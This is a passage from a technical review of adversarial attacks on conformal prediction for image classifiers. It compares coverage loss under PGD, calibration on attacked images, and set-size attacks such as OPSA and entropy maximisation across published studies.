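| Gendler and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 (93.1%) | ℓ2, 0.125 | PGD | HPS | 90% → about 30% |
| Gendler and colleagues | All three | ResNets as above | ℓ2, as above | PGD | APS | 90% → far lower (plot only) |
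| Ghosh and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110, noise-trained (81.7%) | ℓ2, 0.125 | PGD | HPS, APS | 90% → below 80% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110, noise-trained (58.1%) | ℓ2, 0.125 | PGD | HPS, APS | 90% → below 80% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | ImageNet | ResNet-50, noise-trained (68.6%) | ℓ2, 0.25 | PGD | HPS, APS | 90% → below 80% |
| Jeary and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Small network (76.5%) | ℓ2, 0.03 | PGD, 100 steps | HPS | 90% → 87.8% |
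| Jeary and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Small network (76.5%) | ℓ∞, 0.001 | PGD | HPS | 90% → 87.2% |
| Jeary and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | Small network (55.7%) | ℓ2, 0.02 | PGD, 100 steps | HPS | 90% → 89.0% |
| Jeary and colleagues | TinyImageNet | Small network (29.7%) | ℓ2, 0.02 | PGD, 100 steps | HPS | 90% → 88.6% |
| Zargarbashi and Bojchevski | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | Very small radii | Adversarial, plot only | HPS, APS | 90% → near 0% |

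Studies that also attack the calibration images measure something else, so the table leaves them out.

### Why the figures differ

Training explains most of the difference between the first two studies. The appendix to *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction* lists accuracies for both kinds of network. On CIFAR-10, PGD cut the ordinary ResNet's accuracy from 90.0% to 26.7%, but the noise-trained one's only from 81.7% to 67.8%. If coverage fell by as many points as accuracy did, as it roughly did for Gendler's ResNets, the noise-trained networks' coverage would be about 76% on CIFAR-10, 74% on CIFAR-100 and 78% on ImageNet, which is consistent with the reported "below 80%". When these papers call conformal prediction "vanilla", they mean only that the conformal step is ordinary, and the network may already be fairly robust.

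The evidence is also narrower than the number of papers suggests. The appendix reports accuracies for ordinary networks that match those of Gendler and colleagues to within a tenth of a point, before and after the attack, so the two groups probably tested the same or nearly the same networks. Gendler and colleagues downloaded two of their three ResNets from an earlier project on robust classification, and Zargarbashi and Bojchevski took their image models from the same project. A catastrophic loss of coverage is well documented for this family of networks, but none of these papers tested a large modern image model.

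Jeary and colleagues' much smaller budgets don't fully explain their mild results. On CIFAR-10, their predictor lost about 0.7 points of coverage for each 0.01 of ℓ2 budget, while Gendler's ResNet lost about 5. On CIFAR-100, the rates were 0.5 and 4.9. If coverage kept falling at Jeary and colleagues' CIFAR-10 rate, it would be about 81% at a budget of 0.125, compared with 27% for Gendler's ResNet. This comparison is rough because coverage may not fall linearly, but the networks probably matter too. Shallow networks may have gentler gradients, which would slow the loss of coverage, although Jeary and colleagues did not measure the gradients.

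Low accuracy also changes what the attacker has to achieve. On TinyImageNet, the model was wrong on 70% of clean images, and its prediction sets averaged 38 labels. Every label in an HPS set has at least the cut-off probability, and the probabilities sum to one, so the cut-off is at most 1/38, or about 2.6%. Pushing the true label out of first place gains the attacker little, because the label stays in the set until its probability falls below that cut-off.

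The choice of norm explains why, in the table, the ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.001 lowered coverage slightly more than the ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.03 (2.8 points against 2.2), despite its numerically smaller budget. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image move by 0.001, the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of about 0.055, nearly twice the ℓ2 budget.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski plot near-zero coverage, which is harder to reconcile with the 27% that Gendler and colleagues found, since both groups used a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski calibrated on only 100 to 250 images, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because calibrating on 100 images adds a standard deviation of about three points to one run, and they averaged 100 runs. A larger radius, a stronger attack or different training could each explain it. Their plot supports the finding that coverage collapses, but it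 doesn't establish the coverage at a budget of 0.125.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested ordinary networks with random noise, drawing 128 perturbations per test image within the same ℓ2 budgets. Coverage fell below the 90% target on all three benchmarks, though again the size of the shortfall appears only in a plot. Random noise alone breaks exchangeability with clean calibration data, so part of the coverage loss under attack may not depend on the attacker's skill.

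### How realistic the budgets are

Research on robust CIFAR-10 classifiers usually allows an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, four times the budget that Gendler and colleagues used and about 17 times the largest one in Jeary's ℓ2 tests. The 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file give a sense of scale. If every change must be a whole level, the budgets allow the following on a CIFAR image with 3,072 values:

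- With 0.03, the attacker can change 58 values by one level each.
- With 0.125, they can change 1,016 values by one level each, about a third of the image.
- With 0.5, they can change every value by two levels and still have some budget left.

Even the largest of these changes would be very hard to see. The ImageNet budget of 0.25 is numerically larger but smaller relative to the image. It allows an attacker to change fewer than 3% of the about 150,000 values in each cropped picture by one level, yet coverage still fell to 38%.

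A loss of coverage in an undefended predictor is a stronger result when the budget is small, because every perturbation allowed at 0.125 is also allowed at 0.5. Worst-case coverage at 0.5 therefore can't be higher than at 0.125, and for the CIFAR-10 ResNet it is at most 27%. A small budget also makes a defence look better, because a predictor that keeps its coverage at 0.125 may lose it at 0.5. The choice of budgets may also reflect the methods these papers propose. The guarantee of Gendler and colleagues requires more smoothing noise or a looser threshold as the budget grows, and either can enlarge the sets. Jeary and colleagues rely on software that computes bounds on a network's output, and these bounds become too loose to be useful on large networks. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski point out that Jeary's budget of 0.02 is smaller than any radius in their own main experiments.

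Very small budgets also raise a practical problem for the attacker, because PGD normally works with unrounded numbers. An ℓ∞ change of 0.001 is about a quarter of a brightness level, so saving the attacked image in an ordinary 8-bit file would round every value back to the original and undo the attack. This is a problem for an attacker who uploads a photograph, but not for one who can feed numbers directly to the model. At a budget of 0.125, rounding would alter the perturbation without necessarily removing it, and an attacker could search for perturbations made of whole levels from the start. The coverage figures in the table don't measure how well that would work.

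These attacks also assume that the attacker has the model's gradients and the true label, but an attack can succeed without the gradients. Ghosh and colleagues tested NATTACK, a black-box method that learns a distribution of successful perturbations around an image. They allowed it up to 1,000 iterations per image and an ℓ2 budget of 0.125. Ordinary conformal prediction fell short of its guaranteed 90% coverage on both CIFAR benchmarks, even though the networks had been trained on noisy images. The results appear only in plots, so they don't establish how much weaker NATTACK is than PGD.

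Every experiment in the table attacks all of the test images, but a real attacker might alter only a few. If an attacker perturbed a random 5% of the images sent to Gendler's CIFAR-10 predictor, overall coverage would fall from 90% to about 87%. At 1%, it would still be above 89%. An operator who checked only average coverage could easily attribute such a drop to chance, even though the prediction sets for most of the attacked images would omit the true label.

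## Why the same attack can show up as lost coverage or as larger sets

Gendler and colleagues measured 27% coverage on CIFAR-10 because they attacked the test images with PGD but calibrated on clean images. If they had also attacked the calibration images, the threshold would have risen, coverage would have stayed near 90%, and the prediction sets would have grown.

### Attacking the calibration set

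A defender can do this because they have the model and the calibration labels. They perturb each calibration example with the attack they expect, compute the true label's score on the perturbed input, and take the usual quantile. In the running example with 19 calibration examples, the threshold is still the 18th smallest score, but the scores now come from attacked inputs. Suppose this raises the threshold from 0.58 to 0.95, so that a label needs a probability of only 0.05 to enter the set. The table shows the results for the clean input from earlier and for its attacked version, which has probabilities of 0.30 for the true label and 0.60, 0.07 and 0.03 for the others. The middle row assumes that the defender calibrated on a weaker attack than the attacker used.

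| Calibration examples | Threshold | Lowest probability allowed | Set for the attacked input | Set for the clean input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.58 | 0.42 | Second label only | True label only |
| Weaker attack | 0.68 | 0.32 | Second label only | True label only |
| Same attack | 0.95 | 0.05 | True, second and third labels | All four labels |

With matching calibration, the true label is back in the set, along with two wrong ones. The coverage guarantee returns because the attack is a fixed rule that turns each labelled input into a perturbed one. If the 20 data points were exchangeable before the attack, they remain exchangeable after the same rule is applied to all of them, so the test score is again equally likely to take any of the 20 positions. This holds however destructive the attack is, but it requires the defender to use the attacker's procedure, including the same loss,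 budget and number of steps.

The last column shows the downside for the clean input. The defender has one threshold for all inputs and usually can't tell which ones an attacker has altered. At 0.95, the clean input's set contains all four labels, so it rules nothing out.

For a given model, score and attack, each threshold gives one coverage and one average set size on attacked inputs. Calibrating on clean data gives a different threshold from calibrating on attacked data, so the coverage and set size differ too. A paper that reports 27% coverage with small sets and one that reports 90% coverage with huge sets may therefore be describing the same damage.

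### Standard networks under a matching attack

In *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) measured how large the sets become. They attacked image classifiers that had standard training, using 100 steps of PGD and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which is common in research on robust classifiers. They used a fifth of the held-out images for calibration and the rest for testing, and attacked both parts in the same way. They tested APS and RAPS, a variant of APS that penalises labels far down the ranking, with a target of 90% coverage.

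Under attack, coverage held with both scores, but the average set size came close to the number of classes on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The exact sizes appear only in a plot. On clean images, the same models gave average sets of 1.03 and 2.39 labels. A predictor that ignores the image and always returns the same nine CIFAR-10 labels has 90% coverage, because the classes are equally common. Sets of nearly ten labels therefore carry almost no information about the image.

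The sets grow because the attack makes the model confidently wrong. When nearly all the probability is on wrong labels ranked above the true one, the true label's APS score is close to 1. If most calibration examples are like this, the threshold is also close to 1, and the sets include almost every label. This happens even if the attacker isn't trying to enlarge the sets, whereas OPSA and the entropy-raising attack that Liu and colleagues also tried are meant to enlarge them.

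Liu and colleagues attribute the practice of attacking both calibration and test images to Gendler and colleagues, whose paper describes attacking only the test images. A reader who accepts this attribution could conclude that the two papers disagree about whether coverage holds under attack.

When coverage no longer shows how the damage grows with the attack budget, set size still does. Liu and colleagues varied the budget on Caltech-256, a benchmark with 257 classes, using a network trained on perturbed images (adversarial training). They again applied the same attack to the calibration and test images.

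| ℓ∞ budget | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 92.7% | 21.9 |
| 8/255 | 91.4% | 43.2 |
| 12/255 | 89.7% | 78.8 |
| 16/255 | 90.2% | 136.9 |

Quadrupling the budget changed coverage by about three points but made the sets six times as large. Someone who looked only at coverage would conclude that the larger budget had almost no effect.

However, an attack that fools the classifier less often can produce larger sets. On CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues compared PGD with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of their adversarially trained network to 24.9%, and PGD to 28.5%. But when they calibrated on the same attack used at test time, the sets averaged 14.3 labels under AutoAttack and 23.8 under PGD. A likely reason is that AutoAttack counts as successful once the top prediction is wrong, even if the true label is still ranked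 near the top. A defender who calibrated on AutoAttack because of its reputation as the stronger attack would probably get a threshold that is too low for PGD.

### When the defender guesses the wrong strength

In practice, the defender has to choose the calibration attack before seeing the real one. Qian and Xing, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, studied what happens when the two differ in strength. They used the HPS score and small perturbations. An attack of strength ε_test lowers the true label's probability by about ε_test times the gradient norm. They prove that attacking the calibration set with strength ε_cal also lowers the probability cut-off, by about ε_cal · c, where c is the average gradient norm among examples at the cut-off. If the test inputs near the cut-off have similar gradients, the two effects combine to give roughly

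coverage − (1 − α) ≈ (ε_cal − ε_test) · c · g

where g is again the density of true-label probabilities at the cut-off. Their published bound has a larger constant, but its attack term also disappears when the strengths match. A defender who overestimates the attacker gets more coverage than planned, along with larger sets than necessary. One who underestimates the attacker loses coverage.

Qian and Xing trained a ResNet-50 variant and a vision transformer on four benchmarks. They attacked the calibration images with the single-step fast gradient sign method at an ℓ∞ strength of 8/255 or 16/255, then varied the attack strength on the test images. The table shows results for the ResNet on CIFAR-100 with clean training and a 90% coverage target.

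| Strength at test | Coverage, calibrated at 8/255 | Set size | Coverage, calibrated at 16/255 | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 96.8% | 82.2 | – | – |
| 8/255 | 90.7% | 78.3 | – | – |
| 10/255 | 87.4% | 75.6 | 95.8% | 89.8 |
| 14/255 | 81.2% | 70.5 | 92.0% | 86.0 |
| 16/255 | – | – | 90.6% | 84.4 |
| 22/255 | – | – | 85.3% | 79.8 |

Coverage is close to 90% when the calibration and test attacks have the same strength, higher when the test attack is weaker, and lower when it is stronger. At a test strength of 14/255, the choice of calibration strength alone changes coverage by almost 11 points. The sets are very large in every row, even at a test strength of 2/255, because the threshold was calibrated on a much stronger attack. As the test attack gets stronger, the sets shrink from 82 labels to 71 while coverage drops by more than 15 points, so an operator watching for growing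 sets would see the opposite.

The theory also predicts that coverage stays within a chosen distance of the target over a range of test strengths. Raising the calibration strength should move this range upwards without changing its width. In the ResNet results, coverage stays between 88% and 92% for test strengths of 7/255 to 9/255 when calibration uses 8/255, and for 14/255 to 18/255 when it uses 16/255. The range moves as predicted but also widens, which is not surprising because the theory describes very small perturbations, while these attacks are large enough to cause most of the damage at lower strengths.

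Some adversarially trained models behave differently. A vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 images attacked at 12/255 had 90.0% coverage when the calibration and test attacks were both at 8/255. Weakening the test attack to 2/255 lowered coverage to 70.7%, when it should have raised it. A stronger calibration attack didn't always raise this model's coverage either. With the test attack at 10/255, strengthening the calibration attack from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered coverage from 91.2% to 88.8%.

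The training method may explain this. Models trained on single-step attacks can learn to recognise the pattern of the perturbation, and then do better on strongly attacked images than on weakly attacked ones. If so, calibrating on the strongest plausible attack is not necessarily cautious, because the true label's score may not rise with the strength of the perturbation.

Qian and Xing varied only the strength of the attack and used the same single-step method throughout, so their experiments don't show what happens when a defender calibrates on the fast gradient sign method and the attacker uses PGD. Their tables also report zero coverage and empty sets at every test strength for an MNIST model with adversarial training at 4/255. Since the guarantee applies when the calibration and test strengths match, these results look like a failed run and are weak evidence about the attack.

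### Calibrating on several attacks

A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can prepare for several. Luo, Bao and colleagues (2024) tried this on small medical images in *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging*. They computed one threshold for clean images and one for each of four attacks, then used the largest. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method, PGD, Carlini–Wagner (which searches for a small perturbation that causes a misclassification) and SPSA (which estimates gradients from queries).

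The table shows results for a ResNet-18 with clean training and the APS score on OrganAMNIST, a benchmark of abdominal CT images with 11 classes. "Matching" means the defender knew which of the five possibilities applied.

| Test images | Coverage, matching threshold | Set size | Coverage, largest threshold | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.2% | 1.27 | 99.7% | 5.01 |
| Fast gradient sign | 89.9% | 8.08 | 97.1% | 9.58 |
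| PGD | 90.5% | 8.90 | 90.0% | 8.93 |
| SPSA | 89.2% | 7.69 | 97.7% | 9.46 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 89.7% | 7.74 | 97.6% | 9.34 |

PGD evidently determines the largest threshold, since its results hardly change. Coverage under the other attacks is now well above the target. The worst result is in the first row, where a patient whose scan was not attacked gets an average of five candidate organs instead of one or two. On PathMNIST, which has nine classes of colon tissue, sets for clean images grew from 2.19 labels to 8.05.

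Adversarial training sharply reduced this growth in set size. With a network trained on PGD images, the sets for clean OrganAMNIST images averaged 1.24 labels with either threshold, and those for PGD images grew only from 1.43 to 1.57. These figures may be optimistic, because most of Luo and colleagues' formulas compute the perturbations on the original, undefended network. An attacker who targeted the retrained network directly might do more damage.

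The largest threshold protects against any single attack on the list applied to every input, but not necessarily against an attacker who chooses the best attack for each input. Suppose that PGD and SPSA would each leave a different 10% of the inputs uncovered. An attacker who chose between them for each input could leave 20% uncovered. The possible loss is larger with more attacks on the list.

Carlevaro, Oneto and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient and Robust Conformal Prediction under a Realistic Threat Model*, close this gap by changing the order of the steps. They first run every attack on the list against each calibration example and keep the version that gives the true label its lowest probability, then compute the threshold from those versions. For scores that rise as the true label's probability falls, such as HPS, no attack on the list can raise a test input's score above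 the score of its worst version. The 90% guarantee therefore covers every attack on the list and any mixture of them.

Their results show how much depends on the list. They tested a highly robust CIFAR-10 network under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, using each attack in turn for both calibration and testing. Coverage stayed at 90% or 91%. The average set had 2.53 labels with the fast gradient sign method and 6.94 with the basic iterative method, which repeats the same kind of step many times. Taking the worst of all the attacks for each image gave 7.08. On ImageNet, with a standard ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255, the choice of attack mattered even more:

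- DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the top prediction, gave sets of 39 labels.
- The fast gradient sign method gave sets of 499 labels.
- PGD gave sets of all 1,000 labels, with 100% coverage.

Coverage under PGD probably exceeded the target because the attack drove so many true-label probabilities to zero that their scores tied at the maximum. If a defender calibrated this network on DeepFool, the threshold would suit sets of 39 labels, and PGD would very likely push most true labels out of the sets. Carlevaro and colleagues report no test of an attack outside the list, so the size of that loss in coverage is unknown.

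Another of their comparisons is harder to interpret. They repeated the ℓ2 experiment of Jeary and colleagues and listed PGD as the only attack. Their method reached 90% or 91% coverage, but ordinary conformal prediction with clean calibration still had 88% or 89%, so the attack had reduced coverage only slightly. Their method also gave smaller sets than the ordinary one, with 12.3 labels against 35.9 on TinyImageNet. Attacked calibration can't shrink the sets by itself, because with the same model and score it can only raise the threshold or leave it unchanged, and a higher threshold never removes a label. The two predictors must have differed in some other way, so the comparison doesn't show that protection against a known attack is possible without larger sets.

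### Known attacks or every possible perturbation

Defenders rarely know the attack in advance, which weakens the case for attacked calibration. Liu and colleagues name this as a limitation of their study, and Carlevaro and colleagues accept that their method is less effective against an attack the defender doesn't know about. They answer that the defender can add a new attack to the list once someone discovers it, then recompute the threshold without retraining the model. This makes updates practical, but until the defender makes one, the sets may omit true labels without looking unusual, and the defender needs labelled examples of attacked inputs to notice.

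The alternative is a certified coverage floor, a proven lower bound on coverage under every perturbation within the budget. Carlevaro and colleagues argue that such protection is too pessimistic. Finding the worst perturbation for a neural network is computationally intractable in general, so a certificate also guards against perturbations that no practical attacker could find. They call such claims unfalsifiable because nobody can carry out those attacks.

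In one comparison on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.03, ordinary sets averaged 1.75 labels and had 89% coverage under PGD. The two certified methods of Jeary and colleagues averaged 4.51 and 5.06 labels, with coverage of 99% and 100%. Correcting a measured shortfall of one percentage point would therefore make users' sets more than two and a half times as large. Implausible perturbations may not account for all of this increase, because loose bounds on the network's output also enlarge the sets, even where no harmful perturbation exists.

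An attack that stayed within the budget and brought coverage clearly below the certified floor would refute the claim, so calling it unfalsifiable goes too far. But experiments can't settle whether the extra protection will ever be needed. Computational intractability is also weak reassurance, because it concerns the hardest cases, and a better algorithm could still find damaging perturbations for a particular network. The difference between DeepFool and PGD on ImageNet shows how far one known attack can fall short of another.

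Lists have an advantage when the attack has no natural budget. For instance, the fabricated conversations that Hu and Su used against language models don't fit inside a norm ball, but a defender could still add them to the calibration data. Attacks that do have a budget support the objection, because the defender has to fix the threshold first and the attacker can then look for a perturbation that isn't on the list.

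## Attacks built to enlarge the set

The large sets in the experiments so far were mostly a by-product of attacks aimed at misclassification, combined with attacked calibration. A size attack is meant to enlarge the sets. The attacker tries to bring the scores of many labels to or below the threshold at once, preferably including the true label's so that coverage holds, a possibility Cresswell points out. On graphs, attackers can do this by changing edges.

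Even one extra label can matter when a system acts on its own only if the prediction set has a single label. Hu and Su studied such a system, which passes all other questions to a human. One defence enlarged the average set for attacked questions from 2.44 to 3.31 of four options, and the share that the system handled alone fell from 9.2% to 2.6%. A size attack would have the same effect and could send human reviewers more cases than they can handle.

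In the simplest attack on set size, which Luo and colleagues model, the attacker picks from a list of known attacks the one that affects set size most. A more direct attack runs PGD on an objective that measures set size.

### The soft set size

The size of a prediction set is a count over all K labels:

|C(x)| = Σ_k 1{ s(x, k) ≤ q }

Each term is 1 if label k is in the set and 0 if it is not, so the count gives gradient steps nothing to follow. Stutz and colleagues replace each term with the kind of sigmoid described earlier for coverage attacks, which gives the soft set size:

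M_T(x) = Σ_k σ( (q − s(x, k)) / T )

A label well inside the threshold adds nearly 1 to the sum, a label exactly on it adds 1/2, and a label far outside adds almost nothing. As the temperature T approaches zero, the sum approaches the actual set size, provided no label lies exactly on the threshold. Stutz and colleagues train models to make this sum small, while an attacker changes the input to a fixed model to make it large.

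In the four-class example, with the HPS score, a cut-off of 0.42 and T = 0.05, the clean input has a soft size of 0.97 and a true size of one. If the attacker changes the probabilities to 0.48 each for the true label and its closest rival and 0.02 each for the other two labels, the soft size rises to 1.54 and the true size to two.

The temperature can be too low or too high to guide the attack. At T = 0.01, the rival's term on the clean input is about 0.00000004, so it gives the attacker almost no gradient. At T = 1, the sigmoid is nearly a straight line over the range of possible probabilities, so the sum depends almost entirely on the total probability, which is always one. Both inputs then have a soft size of 1.83.

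With many classes, the soft size can also be far too high. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Training with Provably Controllable Learning Bounds* shows it staying well above the real set size throughout training on CIFAR-100. Excluded labels can cause such a gap because each one adds a little to the soft size. With a cut-off of 0.02 and T = 0.01, a label with almost no probability still adds 0.12, so 98 of them add nearly 12. An attacker can therefore raise the soft size without adding any labels to the set.

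### How OPSA works

The soft set size depends on the threshold q, which an attacker may not know. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, Bao, Dang and colleagues proposed OPSA (Optimal Size Attack) for an attacker who doesn't know the defender's α. OPSA replaces q with the true label's score on the perturbed input.

The attack works on logits, the raw outputs f_k(x) that the softmax function turns into probabilities. A higher logit means a better fit. For a perturbation δ, the objective is

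M_T(x + δ) = Σ_k σ( (f_k(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ)) / T )

where y is the true label. OPSA maximises this with the usual PGD loop, from a random start. In each round, it reads all K logits for the perturbed image, subtracts the true label's logit from each, applies the sigmoid, adds up the results and follows the gradient of the sum. The implementation takes its steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel value, and the projection also keeps all pixel values between 0 and 1. The main experiments use ten rounds.

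The attacker needs the true label, but not α or the calibration set. An attacker without the label could use the model's prediction on the clean image instead, though this would be wrong whenever the model misclassifies that image.

### A smoothed rank of the true label

As T approaches zero, each sigmoid in OPSA's objective becomes 1 for a label with a higher logit than the true one and 0 for a label with a lower logit. The true label is compared with itself and always adds 1/2. If no other label ties with it, the limit is

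M_T → 1/2 + (number of labels ranked above y) = rank(y) − 1/2

OPSA therefore maximises a smoothed version of the true label's rank, which is the number of labels from the top-ranked one down to and including the true one. For HPS, this rank always equals the set size when the threshold is the true label's score, but the two can differ at any other threshold.

Bao and colleagues use T = 1. Since f_k − f_y = log(p_k / p_y), the objective then has a simple form in probabilities:

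M_1 = 1/2 + Σ_{k≠y} p_k / (p_k + p_y)

The table applies it to the four-class example, with the clean HPS cut-off of 0.42 and the clean APS threshold of 0.90. The true label's probability comes first.

| Probabilities | OPSA objective | Cross-entropy | HPS set | APS set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 (clean) | 1.11 | 0.60 | True label | True label and one or two others |
| 0.49, 0.47, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.07 | 0.71 | True and second labels | True label, plus the second one 87% of the time |
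| 0.10, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.58 | 2.30 | Second label | Second label, plus the true one 20% of the time |
| 0.10, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 2.75 | 2.30 | Empty | Three wrong labels |

Cross-entropy is the same in the last two rows, but OPSA favors the last one, where three wrong labels rank above the true label instead of one. Favoring many such labels distinguishes OPSA from ordinary PGD.

The table also shows that OPSA can work against its stated aim when the threshold is clean. The second row is a successful size attack on HPS, yet OPSA gives it a lower value than the clean input. The last row has the highest value but produces an empty HPS set and an APS set without the true label. A label at rank r always has a probability of at most 1/r, because at least r labels are as probable as it is. With a cut-off of 0.42, a true label ranked third or lower cannot be in the HPS set, so OPSA is also a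 coverage attack under clean calibration.

An example in the appendix to Bao and colleagues' paper has the same problem. A perturbation changes the logits of four labels, the first of which is the true one, from 3, 5, 3 and 0.6 to 2.5, 5.5, 3.25 and 0.5. The paper describes the set as growing from the first two labels to the first three. But the first and third labels tie before the attack, so no cut-off could include only one of them. No fixed cut-off lets this perturbation enlarge the set while keeping the true label in it.

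When the calibration data are attacked, the threshold rises to cover the attacked true labels, so pushing those labels down the ranking usually enlarges the sets. Theory supports this link only weakly. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Training with Provably Controllable Learning Bounds* proves that the average set size is at most the average rank of the true label plus K(1 − α + 1/(n+1)), but for 100 classes and a 90% target, the second term alone exceeds 90 labels. The evidence for OPSA therefore has to come from experiments.

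### How much larger the sets became

Bao and colleagues tested OPSA with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and attacked both the calibration and test images. They used a ResNet-34 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-50 for mini-ImageNet. Coverage stayed between 88% and 92% throughout, as calibrating on attacked images should ensure, so the results are compared by set size.

Every network had adversarial training. TRADES and MART refine training on PGD images. BETA training uses an attack that looks for the single wrong label that can gain the most over the true one, and the last network was trained on OPSA attacks. The table gives average set sizes, with PGD run for 40 steps.

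| Training method | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, OPSA | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 7.07 | 5.77 | 7.29 | 64.95 | 32.00 | 65.56 |
| PGD | 4.47 | 4.16 | 4.50 | 38.22 | 33.06 | 39.23 |
| TRADES | 3.97 | 2.66 | 4.02 | 32.04 | 13.70 | 32.30 |
| MART | 5.19 | 3.95 | 5.40 | 35.14 | 13.58 | 35.38 |
| BETA | 6.84 | 7.71 | 7.34 | 71.12 | 75.10 | 75.25 |
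| OPSA | 3.24 | 2.36 | 3.11 | 33.74 | 13.42 | 32.07 |

On the first four networks, OPSA's sets are only 0.7% to 4% larger than PGD's. Its margins over AutoAttack are much wider, but AutoAttack is a weak baseline for set size because it is designed to cause wrong predictions. On the CIFAR-10 network trained with the fast gradient sign method, AutoAttack lowered accuracy more than OPSA did (to 24.0%, compared with 30.2%) but produced smaller sets.

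The two objectives have enough in common to explain why PGD comes so close. Cross-entropy can be written as

−log p_y = log( 1 + Σ_{k≠y} exp(f_k − f_y) )

Both objectives increase whenever any wrong label gains on the true one. Cross-entropy gives most weight to the strongest wrong label, but PGD uses all its steps, and by the end many labels may have overtaken the true one. The BETA attack concentrates on one wrong label and enlarges the sets much less. On the TRADES networks, its sets averaged 2.77 labels on CIFAR-10 and 20.38 on CIFAR-100, compared with 4.02 and 32.30 for OPSA.

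Some of OPSA's small margins may come from differences in coverage or variation between experiments rather than from the attack. Its two largest relative gains over PGD among the first four networks are on CIFAR-10, for the networks trained with fast gradient sign and MART. Coverage was higher under OPSA in both cases, at 89.6% against 88.3% and 90.5% against 89.0%, and higher coverage requires larger sets even if the scores are the same. The CIFAR-100 results vary between experiments. For the OPSA-trained network at T = 1, the set size is 32.07 labels in the main results and 33.30 in a separate test of the temperature. That difference of 1.23 labels is larger than OPSA's lead over PGD on any of the first four CIFAR-100 networks.

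AutoAttack produced larger sets than OPSA on the BETA-trained CIFAR-10 network, and PGD did so on both CIFAR networks trained on OPSA. The PGD result is unsurprising, since those networks had learned to resist OPSA in particular.

OPSA's largest defeat, on mini-ImageNet, reflects the network more than the attack. With PGD training, OPSA's sets averaged 40.00 labels, compared with 56.79 for APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, and 56.63 for clean images. This network classified only 4.7% of clean images correctly but 16.7% of PGD images, so it had learned to handle attacked images better than clean ones. The BETA-trained network classified 1.56% of clean images correctly, which is chance for the 64 classes in use. Its sets held about 57.5 labels, or 90% of the classes, with or without an attack, so an attacker had little room to enlarge them.

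The temperature test shows that approximating the rank more closely doesn't make the attack stronger. On CIFAR-100, sets averaged 22.06 labels at T = 0.001, 29.35 at T = 0.1 and 33.30 at T = 1, then stayed at 33.50 from T = 10 upwards. At very low temperatures, the objective is almost a step function and has little gradient. At high temperatures, the sigmoid is nearly linear, which gives

M_T ≈ K/2 + K · (f̄ − f_y) / (4T)

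where f̄ is the average of all the logits. Increasing T further only shrinks the objective without changing which perturbation is best, and Adam largely ignores the scale of the gradient. In its strongest form, then, OPSA simply pushes the true label's logit below the average.

OPSA is at least fast. In a timing test on CIFAR-100 images against the network trained with the fast gradient sign method, ten rounds of OPSA took 26 seconds, 40 steps of PGD took 27 seconds, and AutoAttack took 1,596 seconds.

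### Raising the entropy

Liu and colleagues designed a size attack that doesn't need the true label. It runs PGD to maximise the entropy of the model's output:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest, at log K, when all K labels are equally probable. When the output is flatter, it usually takes more labels to reach a given total probability, so the attack is well suited to enlarging APS sets.

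They tested the attack on CIFAR-100 with APS sets, using the same budget and number of steps as for PGD, and again attacked the calibration images. The table compares it with two attacks designed to reduce accuracy. All three networks were adversarially trained, and "fair" refers to a variant of that training meant to even out robustness across classes.

| Training method | PGD | AutoAttack | Entropy attack |
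|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 23.79 | 14.29 | 23.82 |
| Fair adversarial training | 23.54 | 13.60 | 23.87 |
| TRADES | 27.60 | 12.22 | 27.67 |

The entropy attack's lead over PGD is at most 0.33 labels, with standard deviations between 0.75 and 1.08, so it had no measurable advantage. The two attacks probably enlarge the sets in different ways. PGD moves wrong labels above the true one, which raises the calibrated threshold, while the entropy attack flattens the output so that more labels fit under it.

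With a clean threshold, the difference would matter more. An attacker could flatten the output and leave the true label slightly more probable than the rest. An APS set would then be very large and still contain the true label, which is the goal of a size attack. Against HPS, the same attack can shrink the set instead. If each of the four labels in the running example has a probability of 0.25, none reaches 0.42 and the set is empty.

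Research on clean data also shows that the link between entropy and set size depends on the method. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) finds that dividing all logits by a number above one, which flattens the output, tends to enlarge APS sets even after recalibration. By contrast, *Conformal Correction for Efficiency May be at Odds with Entropy* (2025) reports that when models are adjusted to produce smaller sets, those sets tend to come with higher entropy. An attacker who maximises entropy therefore does not always maximise set size.

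### The largest set each score allows

Both groups calibrated on attacked images, so their results don't show how far an attacker can enlarge a set when the threshold is calibrated on clean images. The nonconformity score limits how large the set can get, whatever the perturbation.

For HPS on probabilities, it is the limit that already applied to the TinyImageNet sets: the labels in a set cannot have a total probability above one. Each of m labels needs at least 1 − q, so

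m ≤ 1 / (1 − q)

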